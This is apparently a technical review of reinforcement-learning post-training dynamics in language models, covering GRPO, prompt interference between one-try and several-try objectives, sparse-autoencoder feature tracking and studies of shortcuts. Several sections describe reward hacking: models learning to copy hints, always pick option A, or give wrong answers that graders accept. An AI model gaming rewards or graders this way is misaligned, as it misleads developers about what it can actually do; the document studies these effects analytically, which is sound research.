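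The same reasoning may explain why runs with equally accurate hints ended so differently. Copying gets an average reward of $q$ and working out the answer gets the model's own accuracy, so copying gets more reward only while the hints are right more often than the model is. If the model learns the arithmetic early in a run, it should stop relying on hints. If it starts copying early, it may get stuck, because once all eight responses in each group copy the hint, they are either all correct or all incorrect, and the group gives no training signal.

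In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used GRPO to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A, so training never penalised the shortcut of always choosing A. They then tested the models with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 99% of the time. It answered about 26% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. On 50 questions from other subjects, it chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training. A rule that works on the training prompts can therefore carry over to prompts where it fails.

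The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, perhaps because they already solved most of the problems. If so, most of their groups contained only correct answers and provided no training signal. But size alone does not prevent a model from learning the shortcut. After the biased training, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, even though it could reach 82% accuracy with shuffled options.

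Two measurements could test whether the hint habit spread from correct-hint prompts to wrong-hint ones. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used both in *Honesty Is a Race*, on tasks where the reward favors one verdict without checking whether it is correct, so the same verdict is right on some prompts and wrong on others. First, they compared gradients to measure how much an update on one prompt changes the odds of that verdict on another. In one set of logic problems, the effect between the two kinds of prompt was 1.03 times the effect among prompts where the verdict was wrong, so an update moved the verdict almost equally on both kinds.

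Second, they removed one kind of prompt from training. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to call programs either correct or buggy, and it received a fixed reward for calling any program correct. After ten steps, the model identified 92% of held-out buggy programs when it trained only on buggy programs, compared with 26% when it also trained on correct ones. This was a single run, but the difference is large.

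The equivalent test in the hint experiment would keep the correct-hint prompts in the batch but set their advantages to zero. If the model still learned to follow wrong hints, the shared-rule explanation would be wrong.

### Fifteen features inside a model

The second language-model experiment tracked traits of the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's activity as a list of features, with only a few active at once. Soubki and colleagues used one with 32,768 features on a middle layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with 2 billion parameters. They scored each response on each feature by taking the feature's highest activation across the response's tokens.

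They selected 15 features before training, based on how the scores correlated with correctness on GSM8K problems. Five had correlations of about 0.26, five were between −0.37 and −0.40, and five controls were close to zero. They did not interpret the features, because they only wanted to see whether the equation tracked them.

Each of three runs then consisted of 20 GRPO updates, with eight responses to each of 32 problems per update. Training changed only the layers above the measured layer, so the same text always received the same score and the transmission term was zero.

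Features whose initial correlation was positive generally rose, and those whose initial correlation was negative generally fell. Most of this change came in the first three to five updates, although correctness in the training batches kept improving, from 16% over the first three batches to 63% over the last three. For individual updates, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02. Both figures cover only the ten features with clear initial correlations. The controls moved less, which makes their changes harder to estimate.

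### Feature 27505

In a second version of the experiment, training changed all 24 layers, so the same text could receive a different score after an update. The correlation between the sum of selection and transmission and the measured changes was again high, above 0.99. Much of that correlation came from large changes over the first three updates, and without them it was about 0.90.

Transmission mattered much more for the features with positive initial correlations. Its average size was 55% of the average measured change for those five features, compared with 2% for the five with negative correlations.

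The clearest example is feature 27505, whose initial correlation with correctness was +0.26. Over the first three updates, selection raised its level by about 0.10, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the measured level fell by about 0.05. Responses that scored high on the feature became more common, while the network's activation on any given text became weaker. Someone who tracked only the average level would conclude that training had selected against the feature.

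The first estimates of the two parts were unreliable. The policy had changed so much in three updates that a few responses dominated the weighted average, and the 512 samples were equivalent to only 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues therefore measured the parts directly by sampling new responses from the updated model and scoring them with both the original and the updated network. Selection is the difference between the old and new models' responses when the original network scores both, and transmission is the difference between the two networks' scores for the new responses. Across the three runs, selection ranged from +0.096 to +0.106 and transmission from −0.143 to −0.157, so the opposite signs are well established.

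### What a pooled correlation near zero leaves out

Soubki and colleagues chose the features by their pooled correlation with correctness, over up to 1,200 responses to 150 problems. For GRPO, that is the wrong figure for choosing controls. A feature that is more active on easy problems, but also in the worse responses to each problem, could have a pooled correlation of zero even though training selects against it. This criticism is an inference from the algebra of the earlier sections, and the direct measurements from the all-layer runs give some reason to take it seriously:

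| Control feature | Initial pooled correlation | Selection over the first three updates (runs 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10288 | +0.016 | −0.048, −0.041, −0.042 |
| 14034 | −0.015 | −0.059, −0.055, −0.052 |
| 1703 | +0.010 | −0.013, −0.019, −0.021 |
| 15128 | +0.017 | −0.012, −0.011, −0.001 |
| 22996 | +0.008 | −0.140, −0.009, −0.042 |

On a second set of 150 problems, all five correlations were within 0.0004 of zero, but the 95% intervals for selection on features 10288, 14034 and 1703 excluded zero in all three runs. Transmission was too small to offset selection, so the levels of these features also fell.

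A negative correlation within problems would explain these results, but there are other possible explanations. The true pooled correlations may not be zero. Their standard error would be about 0.03 with 1,200 independent responses, and it is probably larger here because there were only 150 problems. The controls look more neutral than this uncertainty warrants because the selection rule picked the candidates closest to zero on the second set. The correlations may also have changed during training, since they were measured before the first update and the policy changed quickly afterward.

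Response length is another possible explanation. A feature's score is its highest activation anywhere in the response, so cutting a response short can lower the score but never raise it. The prompt showed four solved problems, and the grader took the last number that followed "Answer:". An untrained model may answer correctly and then continue the pattern with a problem of its own, causing the grader to take the wrong number. Training would then favour stopping after the first answer, which could lower many scores at once. All 15 estimates in the table are negative, which fits a common cause like this better than five unrelated correlations within problems.

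The existing data are enough to test the main explanation, because each problem has eight responses. The test would average the product of group-relative advantage and score for each feature. If the result is clearly negative for 10288 and 14034, the pooled correlation missed a relation that GRPO could act on. Repeating the calculation with each response cut off after its first answer would show how much of the relation comes from length.

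A new training run could test this more decisively. Some of the 32,768 features probably have pooled and within-problem correlations with opposite signs. If GRPO works as the earlier sections describe, selection on these features should mostly follow the within-problem sign.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made similar forecasts in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They took 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them with an old and an edited reward model, and calculated the within-prompt covariance between the change in score and features such as headers, lists and length. They made forecasts from six starting policies and correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which the six forecasts agreed. The covariance explained 82% of the standardised change after 200 steps. In a test with GRPO, where they also divided each reward by the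 standard deviation of rewards within the prompt, they correctly predicted all 22 directions and explained 75% of the standardised change.

This is good evidence that within-prompt covariance can forecast a trait. It does not show that a pooled covariance would do worse, because the rival predictor in their comparison was based on how much the reward fell when they deleted a feature from a response.

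### Accounting and forecasting

Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. Their evidence comes from small models trained on arithmetic for at most 100 updates. Freezing the lower layers made the first feature experiment easy to interpret, but they acknowledge that this may be impractical in realistic training.

They also propose hitchhiking as one route to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Their experiments do not test this, because they measure the undesirable habit of following hints only on the same kind of arithmetic question.

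As a remedy, they suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. In the hint experiment, the penalty would probably have to apply to following correct hints too, since following a wrong one already earned the lowest reward. It would also have to start early, because once every response in a group copies the hint, all of them receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

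Forecasts of what training will do can also become less accurate as training continues. Wang and colleagues used the same covariance to predict how edits to a reward model would affect the gap between its scores and those of stronger judges. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted and actual rankings of six edits had a correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, although the forecasts for formatting and length still held. Three replacements of the reward model with better ones kept their order throughout. The reversal seemed to track how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Covariances recomputed at a later checkpoint had changed in size, and one had changed sign.

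## Objectives that agree on every prompt and conflict on average

In the hint experiment, prompts with correct hints probably taught the model a habit that failed on prompts with wrong ones. Shared parameters can also make two objectives conflict on average even when they agree on every prompt. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) study such a conflict between solving a problem in one try and solving it at least once in several tries. Training a model for success in several tries can lower its success in one try.

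### One try and several tries

Developers often let a model attempt a problem several times, for instance when a program can check each attempt. The usual measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent responses is correct. If a prompt has pass rate $p(x)$, all $k$ responses fail with probability $(1-p(x))^k$. The averages over prompts are therefore

$$J_1 = \mathbb{E}_x[p(x)], \qquad J_k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-p(x))^k\right]$$

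where $J_1$, or pass@1, is ordinary mean accuracy. The chain rule gives the gradient of $J_k$:

$$\nabla J_k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[k(1-p(x))^{k-1}\,\nabla p(x)\right]$$

On any one prompt, the gradient for succeeding at least once in $k$ tries equals the gradient for succeeding in one try multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is never negative. The two objectives therefore differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. With $k = 8$, the weight is 3.8 at a pass rate of 10%, 0.06 at 50%, and less than one millionth at 90%.

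Prompts that the model almost never solves still have little influence, because their own gradients are tiny. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that a prompt's total influence on the update under the k-try objective peaks at a pass rate of $p = 1/(k+1)$, or 11% for eight tries. GRPO's weight for very large groups, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is higher for both easy and hard prompts than for those in between.

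### Prompt interference

Barakat and colleagues define the interference between two prompts as the inner product of the gradients of their pass rates:

$$\kappa(x,x') = \nabla p(x) \cdot \nabla p(x')$$

To compute $\kappa(x,x')$, one multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If an update takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that improves the pass rate on $x$, the pass rate on $x'$ changes by about $\eta\,\kappa(x,x')$. Learning one prompt therefore helps with the other if $\kappa$ is positive and hurts if it is negative. If every prompt had its own parameters, as in the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, $\kappa$ would be zero for any two different prompts.

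Negative interference arises easily when two prompts have nearly identical features but need different answers. Barakat and colleagues give a toy example in which a two-parameter policy faces two such prompts with opposite correct answers. The policy solves the easy prompt about 86% of the time and the hard one about 10%. With $k = 10$, the hard prompt has a weight of 3.88 and the easy one a weight of about 0.0000002, so the easy prompt has almost no effect on the update. One large step raises the average rate of success within ten tries from 83% to 95% but lowers the average rate of success on a single try from 48% to 46%.

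### Three prompts with one shared parameter

The objectives can conflict even with less extreme weights. Suppose the pass rates on three prompts depend on a single parameter, perhaps one that controls how readily the model uses a standard method. Raising the parameter increases the pass rate on two easy prompts and lowers it on a hard one. The slope in the table is the change in a prompt's pass rate per unit increase in the parameter.

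| Prompt | Pass rate | Slope | GRPO weight, very large groups | Weight for $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | +0.10 | 2.50 | 0.032 |
| Easy | 0.8 | +0.10 | 2.50 | 0.032 |
| Hard | 0.1 | −0.18 | 3.33 | 2.916 |
| Sum of slopes, each times its weight | | +0.02 (all weights 1) | −0.10 | −0.52 |

Raising the parameter improves mean accuracy because the slopes sum to +0.02. With GRPO's large-group weights, the weighted sum is $2 \times 2.5 \times 0.1 - 3.33 \times 0.18 \approx -0.1$, and with the weights for four tries it is about −0.52. Both reweighted updates therefore lower the parameter, which reduces mean accuracy.

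If the slopes stay constant, the effect of moving the parameter is:

| Change in parameter | Easy prompts | Hard prompt | Mean accuracy | Success within four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 75% | 19% | 56.3% | 85.4% |
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| +0.5 | 85% | 1% | 57.0% | 67.9% |

A developer who can check several attempts would give up a third of a point of accuracy to gain about seven points in the rate of success within four tries, but a developer whose users see only one answer would not.

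The result for GRPO depends on group size. For groups of eight, Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives weights of about 2.11 on the easy prompts and 2.33 on the hard one. The sum is then +0.002, so the conflict barely disappears. With groups of 16, the sum is about −0.04 and the conflict returns. The k-try objective is much less sensitive to the choice of $k$, and even $k = 2$ produces a conflict in this example.

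### The covariance condition

Proposition 4.1 of Barakat and colleagues states exactly when the two average gradients oppose each other. It uses an agreement score for each prompt, $a(x) = \nabla p(x) \cdot \nabla J_1$, which is the prompt's average interference with all prompts, including itself. A negative score means that learning this prompt lowers mean accuracy. With $w_k(x)$ for the weight $k(1-p(x))^{k-1}$, the proposition is

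$$\nabla J_k \cdot \nabla J_1 = \mathbb{E}_x[w_k\, a] = \mathbb{E}_x[w_k]\,\lVert\nabla J_1\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Cov}_x(w_k, a)$$

The second equality is the definition of covariance, together with the fact that the agreement scores average $\lVert\nabla J_1\rVert^2$, the squared length of the mean-accuracy gradient. That average cannot be negative, so with equal weights no conflict is possible. The gradients oppose each other only if

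$$\mathrm{Cov}_x(w_k, a) < -\,\mathbb{E}_x[w_k]\,\lVert\nabla J_1\rVert^2$$

The objective must put its largest weights on the prompts that agree least with the rest, so that the negative covariance outweighs the positive term. Some prompts must also have negative agreement scores. In the three-prompt example with $k = 4$, the positive term is about 0.00004 and the covariance is about −0.00120.

This covariance is between prompts, but it differs from the one that group-relative training discards. Subtracting the group mean does not remove a link between a prompt's weight and its effect on other prompts. The condition should also become easier to meet late in training, because as $\nabla J_1$ shrinks, the positive term shrinks with its square, while the agreement scores shrink only linearly. Both points are inferences from the proposition.

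Barakat and colleagues also prove that a small enough step along $\nabla J_k$ raises k-try success while lowering one-try success, under a condition somewhat stronger than a negative inner product. If every strongly interfering prompt is harder than all the others, they give a value of $k$ above which conflict is certain, though they note that real prompts may not separate so neatly. The proposition describes one policy at one moment, so it does not imply that accuracy will keep falling.

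### Tests on language models

Barakat and colleagues looked for the conflict in real models by sampling 32 responses to each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems and keeping only the easy and hard problems. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this left 464 problems with pass rates above 85% and 86 with pass rates below 10%. The easy problems generally had positive agreement scores and the hard ones negative scores. The average score was +0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with the k-try weights. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 627 easy problems and only 29 hard ones, the average was +0.030 with equal weights and −0.274 with the k-try weights. The inner products were −0.613 for the Llama model and −181 for the Qwen model, though their sizes are not comparable across models.

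The test was deliberately favourable, since it left out problems of medium difficulty to sharpen the contrast. The gradients covered only the models' final hidden layer. The reported weights also imply that 38 of the Llama model's 86 hard problems had just one correct response in 32, so the individual scores for those problems are very rough. Changing the cut-offs for easy and hard problems did not change the sign for that model.

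In a training experiment without the filtering, Barakat and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for eight-try success, in five runs of 500 steps, and tested it on 500 held-out problems. The last column gives the cosine between the two average gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths and lies between −1 and 1.

| Training step | One-try success | Eight-try success | Cosine |
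|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

One-try success fell by 2.4 percentage points and eight-try success rose by 1.65, each with a 95% margin of about half a point. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the fall, since eight-try success rose. But the experiment had no matching runs trained for one-try success, so it does not show how much of the fall came from the weights. It also covered only one small model and one value of $k$.

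Interference can occur between two easy prompts as well as between an easy prompt and a hard one. On two sets of programming problems, Barakat and colleagues found negative interference in 5.6% of pairs for one model and 23.3% for another. Most of the strongest cases they list involve two problems that the model usually solves. The k-try objective gives such pairs almost no weight, so they cannot explain its conflict with mean accuracy. They could matter for GRPO, though, because it gives weight to easy prompts.

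The trade-off is not inevitable either. Decugis and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the weights during training based on the pass rate and the randomness of the policy's outputs. On a programming benchmark, it beat GRPO without the division by the standard deviation at every number of tries they measured.

### The Reasoning Boundary Paradox

The opposite trade-off appears when training raises accuracy in one try. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. Average accuracy rose steadily. Coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a large number of tries, fell below that of the untrained model after about 300 steps and kept falling. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

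| Benchmark | One try, before → after | Many tries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9% → 28.0% | 81.8% → 84.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.0% → 14.1% | 67.6% → 58.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.7% → 80.4% | 96.0% → 92.8% |
| Minerva | 11.6% → 29.4% | 66.9% → 60.7% |

Across the three models and four benchmarks, one-try accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons and coverage fell in 10. The bottom row of the three-prompt example shows the same pattern. The success rate rises on the easy prompts and falls almost to zero on the hard one, while the mean goes up.

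Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to interference combined with the policy's sampling of its own training data. The model gets many correct responses to learn from on problems it often solves, and few or none on problems it almost never solves. Updates for the easier problems then lower the chance of success on the harder ones, which further reduces their training signal. Decugis and colleagues point out that the model learns problems at different speeds even without interference. But slow learning alone could not push coverage below its starting level. And on held-out problems, any change in the pass rate must come through shared parameters, because training never rewards responses to those problems.

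Qwen2.5-Math models can reason in ordinary language or by writing code. On the training problems, ordinary language was more accurate at the start, and the model increasingly relied on it. The model may have carried this shift over to the Minerva benchmark, where it also abandoned code even though code was initially more accurate. Its performance declined on the Minerva problems it had solved with code.

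The direct measurements of interference are harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues collected correct solutions written by the untrained model and tracked their log-probability as the model trained on other problems. It fell, and larger drops between pairs of checkpoints came with larger losses of coverage. This measure differs from $\kappa$ because the probability of an old solution can fall without lowering the pass rate if the model now prefers another correct solution to the same problem.

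To fix this, they trained only on problems where the model's most likely response was wrong, and changed the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage on AIME 2025 ended at 72.0%, compared with 58.6% under GRPO, and one-try accuracy was about the same. Because they changed the problems and the penalty together, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

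### Conflicts hidden in an overall gradient

Training on a mixture of subjects gives further evidence of conflict, at a coarser level than single prompts. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models on mathematics and general chat together. The mixed models did worse in each domain than models trained on that domain alone, and the two domains' gradients often had a negative inner product. They then removed the opposing part of each gradient, separately in each module of the network. With instruction-following as a third domain, this raised average scores over ordinary mixed training by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for a Qwen model. These gains are better evidence that conflict does harm than a negative inner product alone, because they came from an intervention.

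Measuring conflict module by module matters because conflict in some modules can be offset by agreement in others when gradients are compared over the whole model. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, measured the cosine between gradients for mathematics and question answering during joint training. The cosine for the whole model stayed near zero, but some modules showed consistent conflict and others consistent agreement. When they instead trained a model on one domain after another, its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 59.9 after the question-answering stage, and to 57.7 after a further stage of creative writing.

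An inner product also predicts only the effect of a small step. Over a long run, curvature matters too, because a modest change can do a lot of damage if it lies in a direction to which the earlier skill is especially sensitive. Ding and colleagues identified part of the change as harmful and found that the mathematics objective was four to seven times as curved along that part as along comparable random directions. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of training do not interfere with each other.

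### Disputed measurements

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, appear to contradict the case for interference. They studied hard problems that a model sometimes solves during training but still solves less than 10% of the time at the end. In a model with half a billion parameters, these made up 30% of the problems that it initially solved less than 10% of the time. One possible explanation was that the gradients of incorrect responses cancelled those of correct ones. Chen, He and Zhao compared these gradients within each problem and across the training data, and reported "little gradient interference effect at the rollout level", where a rollout is a single sampled response.

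That test compares right and wrong responses, whereas $\kappa$ compares the directions that raise two prompts' pass rates. A problem's correct and incorrect responses could have perfectly compatible gradients even if learning that problem hurt another. High similarity between the two gradients also doesn't necessarily mean they are compatible. If they leave out the sign of the advantage, similar gradients cancel in the update, because training makes correct responses more likely and incorrect ones less likely. It is unclear from the test's description whether its gradients include that sign.

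In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also measured something closer to prompt interference. They averaged the gradients of each problem's correct responses and compared these averages between problems. Easy problems had very similar gradients, while the stubborn problems' gradients were much less similar to those of all other problems, including other stubborn ones. Low similarity means that progress on other problems does not carry over to the stubborn ones, but only a negative value would mean that it harms them. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model represents the stubborn problems badly.

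Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* that part of this gap comes from measurement. With 200 responses per problem, stubborn problems had a median of eight correct responses whose gradients could be averaged, while easy ones had 65. An average of eight gradients is noisier, which lowers its cosine with any other gradient. In their replication, easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as stubborn ones. When they used 11 correct responses for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% interval 1.26 to 1.88).

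A real difference therefore seems to remain, but only 28 of the 71 stubborn problems had enough correct responses for the matched comparison, and those were probably the easier ones. Chakma and colleagues also found that the stubborn problems do improve, but at roughly a third of the rate of other hard problems. The same rule of thumb for "unlearnable" picked out between 74 and 228 problems, depending on how they combined the results of five training runs. Their analysis, like the original analysis of gradients, relies mainly on a half-billion-parameter model.

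Their criticism does not apply directly to the negative agreement scores that Barakat and colleagues reported, which also rest on few correct responses. Noise makes an estimated gradient longer, and this shrinks a cosine because a cosine is divided by that length. The agreement scores use inner products, which are not divided by length, so independent errors in two gradients leave the average inner product unchanged. The only distortion comes from the prompt's product with itself, which each score includes and which noise makes larger. Sampling noise should therefore have made the hard prompts' scores slightly too high. This is an inference from the definitions, and repeating the measurement with many more responses per hard prompt would test it.

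## Wrong answers that many prompts share

Interference between prompts can also change how often a model gives a particular wrong answer. Graders sometimes accept wrong answers, and a policy that learns to collect rewards this way is said to be reward hacking. Studies disagree about whether training only preserves the mistakes a model already makes or multiplies them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that the outcome depends on the number of prompts for which graders accept the same mistake. They tested this in a model small enough that they could compute the exact probability of every response.

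### The neutral case

Their null model is a form of training that leaves the mix of accepted answers alone. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions). The best policy is then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

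where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. All accepted responses to a prompt have a reward of 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time and rejected answers the other 60%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives them 62%, 21% and 17% of the time. The wrong answer has become twice as common, but it still makes up a quarter of the accepted answers.

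Li and colleagues therefore track the wrong share, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong, calculated for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. In the neutral case, the wrong share stays constant, although a share pooled over all prompts can still drift (discussed in a later section). The idealised update used earlier with the Price equation, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta A}$, also keeps the wrong share constant.

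Real training takes gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty. These steps change the share of wrong answers even on a single prompt, because the policy gradient favours whichever of two accepted answers is already more probable. Measuring the added effect of sharing parameters across prompts therefore requires a comparison with a policy that takes the same kind of steps but has separate parameters for each prompt.

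### How rewards on one prompt move answers on another

For very small gradient steps, the change in a response's log-probability has an exact formula:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y'}\left[\,r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, and $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$. It is large and positive if making $y'$ more likely on prompt $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely on prompt $x$. The formula follows because the policy gradient on each prompt is the covariance between reward and the gradient of the log-probability, and its inner product with the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the change in that log-probability.

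Each term in the sum is a covariance among the responses to a single prompt, so the between-prompt covariance of reward and trait still has no effect. But a response to one prompt now depends on the covariances within all the other prompts. Prompt interference, from the previous section, is the same idea applied to pass rates.

If every prompt has its own parameters, the gradients for two different prompts have no nonzero entries in common. Their inner product is zero, so only the term with $x' = x$ remains. The answers that the grader accepts on other prompts then cannot influence training on this one.

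Li and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work, including Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), which treats the kernel as the model's measure of similarity between samples. Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts, one of which depends only on the feature vectors that the model's last layer uses to predict the next token. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, feature vectors from different samples pointed in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.61 and 0.66. If their inner products are never negative, then through this part of the kernel, rewarding a token in one context raises that token more than any other in every other context. This gives some reason to expect that a repeated wrong answer will spread between prompts in larger models too, though the other part of the kernel may act differently.

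### Accepting and rejecting prompts

Let $h$ be a wrong answer that the grader accepts on some prompts and rejects on others. On a prompt with pass rate $V$, the advantage of $h$ is $1-V$ if the grader accepts it and $-V$ if the grader rejects it, so the update makes $h$ more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. When the gradients for $h$ point in similar directions on different prompts, each update changes the probability of $h$ on all of them. The size of the update also depends on how often the model gives $h$ on that prompt, since an answer that never comes up receives no reward or penalty.

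In the simplest case, the model gives $h$ with the same probability $p$ on every prompt, all the kernel entries are equal, and every prompt has pass rate $V$. If a fraction $u$ of the prompts accepts $h$, the net push is proportional to

$$u(1-V)\,p - (1-u)\,V p = p\,(u - V)$$

The wrong answer becomes more likely if the share of prompts that accept it exceeds the pass rate. With a pass rate of 50%, an answer accepted on three quarters of the prompts becomes more likely, while one accepted on a quarter of them becomes less likely, even on the prompts that reward it. The pass rate rises as the model improves, and once it reaches 90%, the answer accepted on three quarters of the prompts also starts to become less likely.

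In the hint experiment, this rule gives the same 25% turning point as before, because a model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time.

### The weighted threshold and its assumptions

The general version replaces $u$ with a weighted share:

$$u_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_{x' \text{ accepting}} K_{x'}\,\pi_\theta(h \mid x')}{\sum_{x'} K_{x'}\,\pi_\theta(h \mid x')}$$

where $K_{x'}$ is the kernel entry between $h$ on the prompt of interest and $h$ on prompt $x'$. If $W$ is the denominator and $g$ the right answer, the log-odds of the wrong answer against the right one change at the rate

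$$\frac{W}{N}\left(u_{\text{eff}} - V\right) - \frac{1-V}{N}\,K_g\,\pi_\theta(g \mid x)$$

where $K_g$ is the squared length of the right answer's gradient. The last term is the right answer's own gain. It matters little when many prompts share the wrong answer, but it is about as large as the main term when only one prompt accepts it.

This expression does not include the grader's overall error rate. A grader that accepts eight different wrong answers per prompt has eight times the error rate of one that accepts only one, but the threshold for each answer is the same.

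The result relies on the strong assumptions that all prompts have the same pass rate and that the right answers to different prompts have unrelated gradients. It also covers only the effect of $h$ on itself across prompts, not the influence of other answers. In Li and colleagues' small model, that influence was typically about as large as the whole cross-prompt effect. They checked the prediction against the exact cross-prompt change at several points in training. The sign was right for 93% of 28 averages over prompts, but for only 70% of 672 individual prompts. With the simpler formula, which uses the plain share $u$, the figures were 71% and 53%. The threshold is therefore a fair guide to the average direction of the push, but it is unreliable for any given prompt.

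### Sixty-four multiplication problems

The prompts in the experiment were the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible responses were the 100 strings from 00 to 99. The policy was a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters, about a ten-thousandth the size of a small modern language model. For each prompt, the grader accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong string, so its error rate stayed constant. The experiment varied the number of prompts that shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64.

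The model was first trained with supervision, with 3% of the training target on the accepted wrong strings. This brought its accuracy to 44% and its wrong share to 0.128, though it solved some prompts almost always and others almost never. It then had 400 steps of reinforcement learning, with each prompt's exact mean reward as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation. This is the limit of mean-centred GRPO as the group size grows.

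Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds. Li and colleagues chose the learning rate as a developer without access to the truth might, by taking the smallest one whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best.

| | One prompt accepts each wrong string | All prompts accept the same wrong string |
|---|---|---|
| Final wrong share (± standard error) | 0.025 ± 0.005 | 0.160 ± 0.050 |
| Final accuracy | 97.4% | 84.0% |

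The control was a table of free parameters for each prompt, trained from the same starting probabilities as the transformer. Each doubling of the number of prompts that shared a wrong string added 0.018 to the transformer's wrong share but only 0.003 to the table's. Assigning the wrong strings to random sets of prompts, instead of neighbouring ones, gave the same contrast.

A table differs from a transformer in more than what it shares, so a control that used 64 copies of the same transformer, each trained on one prompt, is more convincing. The dependence on the number of prompts that accepted the same wrong string almost disappeared (0.002 per doubling, with a 95% interval that includes zero). When all prompts accepted that string, the copies' wrong share fell by about 0.09 over training, and their final accuracy was 95.9%.

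Comparing the transformer with its copies also shows that sharing can either lower or raise the typical odds of the wrong answer against the right one. Sharing lowered these odds by a factor of about 2.7 when each wrong string belonged to one prompt, and raised them by a factor of about 8 when all prompts accepted the same string.

Li and colleagues varied the number of prompts sharing an answer and the error rate eightfold each. The number of prompts explained 43% of the variance in the change in log-odds, and the error rate explained 12%.

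### Seeds and step sizes

The ten runs average 0.160 but vary widely. Five ended between 0.02 and 0.08, four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56. The median is 0.11, below the starting value, and without the most extreme run the mean would also be about 0.11. At this learning rate, the results show that training no longer suppresses a mistake when all prompts share it, but they do not show that training amplifies the mistake.

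Other settings did produce clear amplification. The next table shows the average change in the wrong share, excluding two settings in which training diverged.

| Training method | Learning rate | One prompt accepts each wrong string | All prompts accept the same one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| | 0.001 (chosen) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
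| | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |
| | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 |

The change in the wrong share is higher in every row when all prompts accept the wrong answer, so the effect of sharing is robust. Whether the wrong share rises or falls depends on the step size. Under Adam, a learning rate of 0.01 raised it in all ten runs, even when only one prompt accepted each wrong string. Sharing does not explain that increase, because the wrong share also rose in the per-prompt tables at large learning rates, by nearly the same amount however many prompts accepted the string.

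The final reward does not indicate how much the wrong share increased. When the wrong answer was accepted on every prompt, the final reward rounded to 1.000 at Adam learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, while the change in the wrong share ranged from +0.028 to +0.869.

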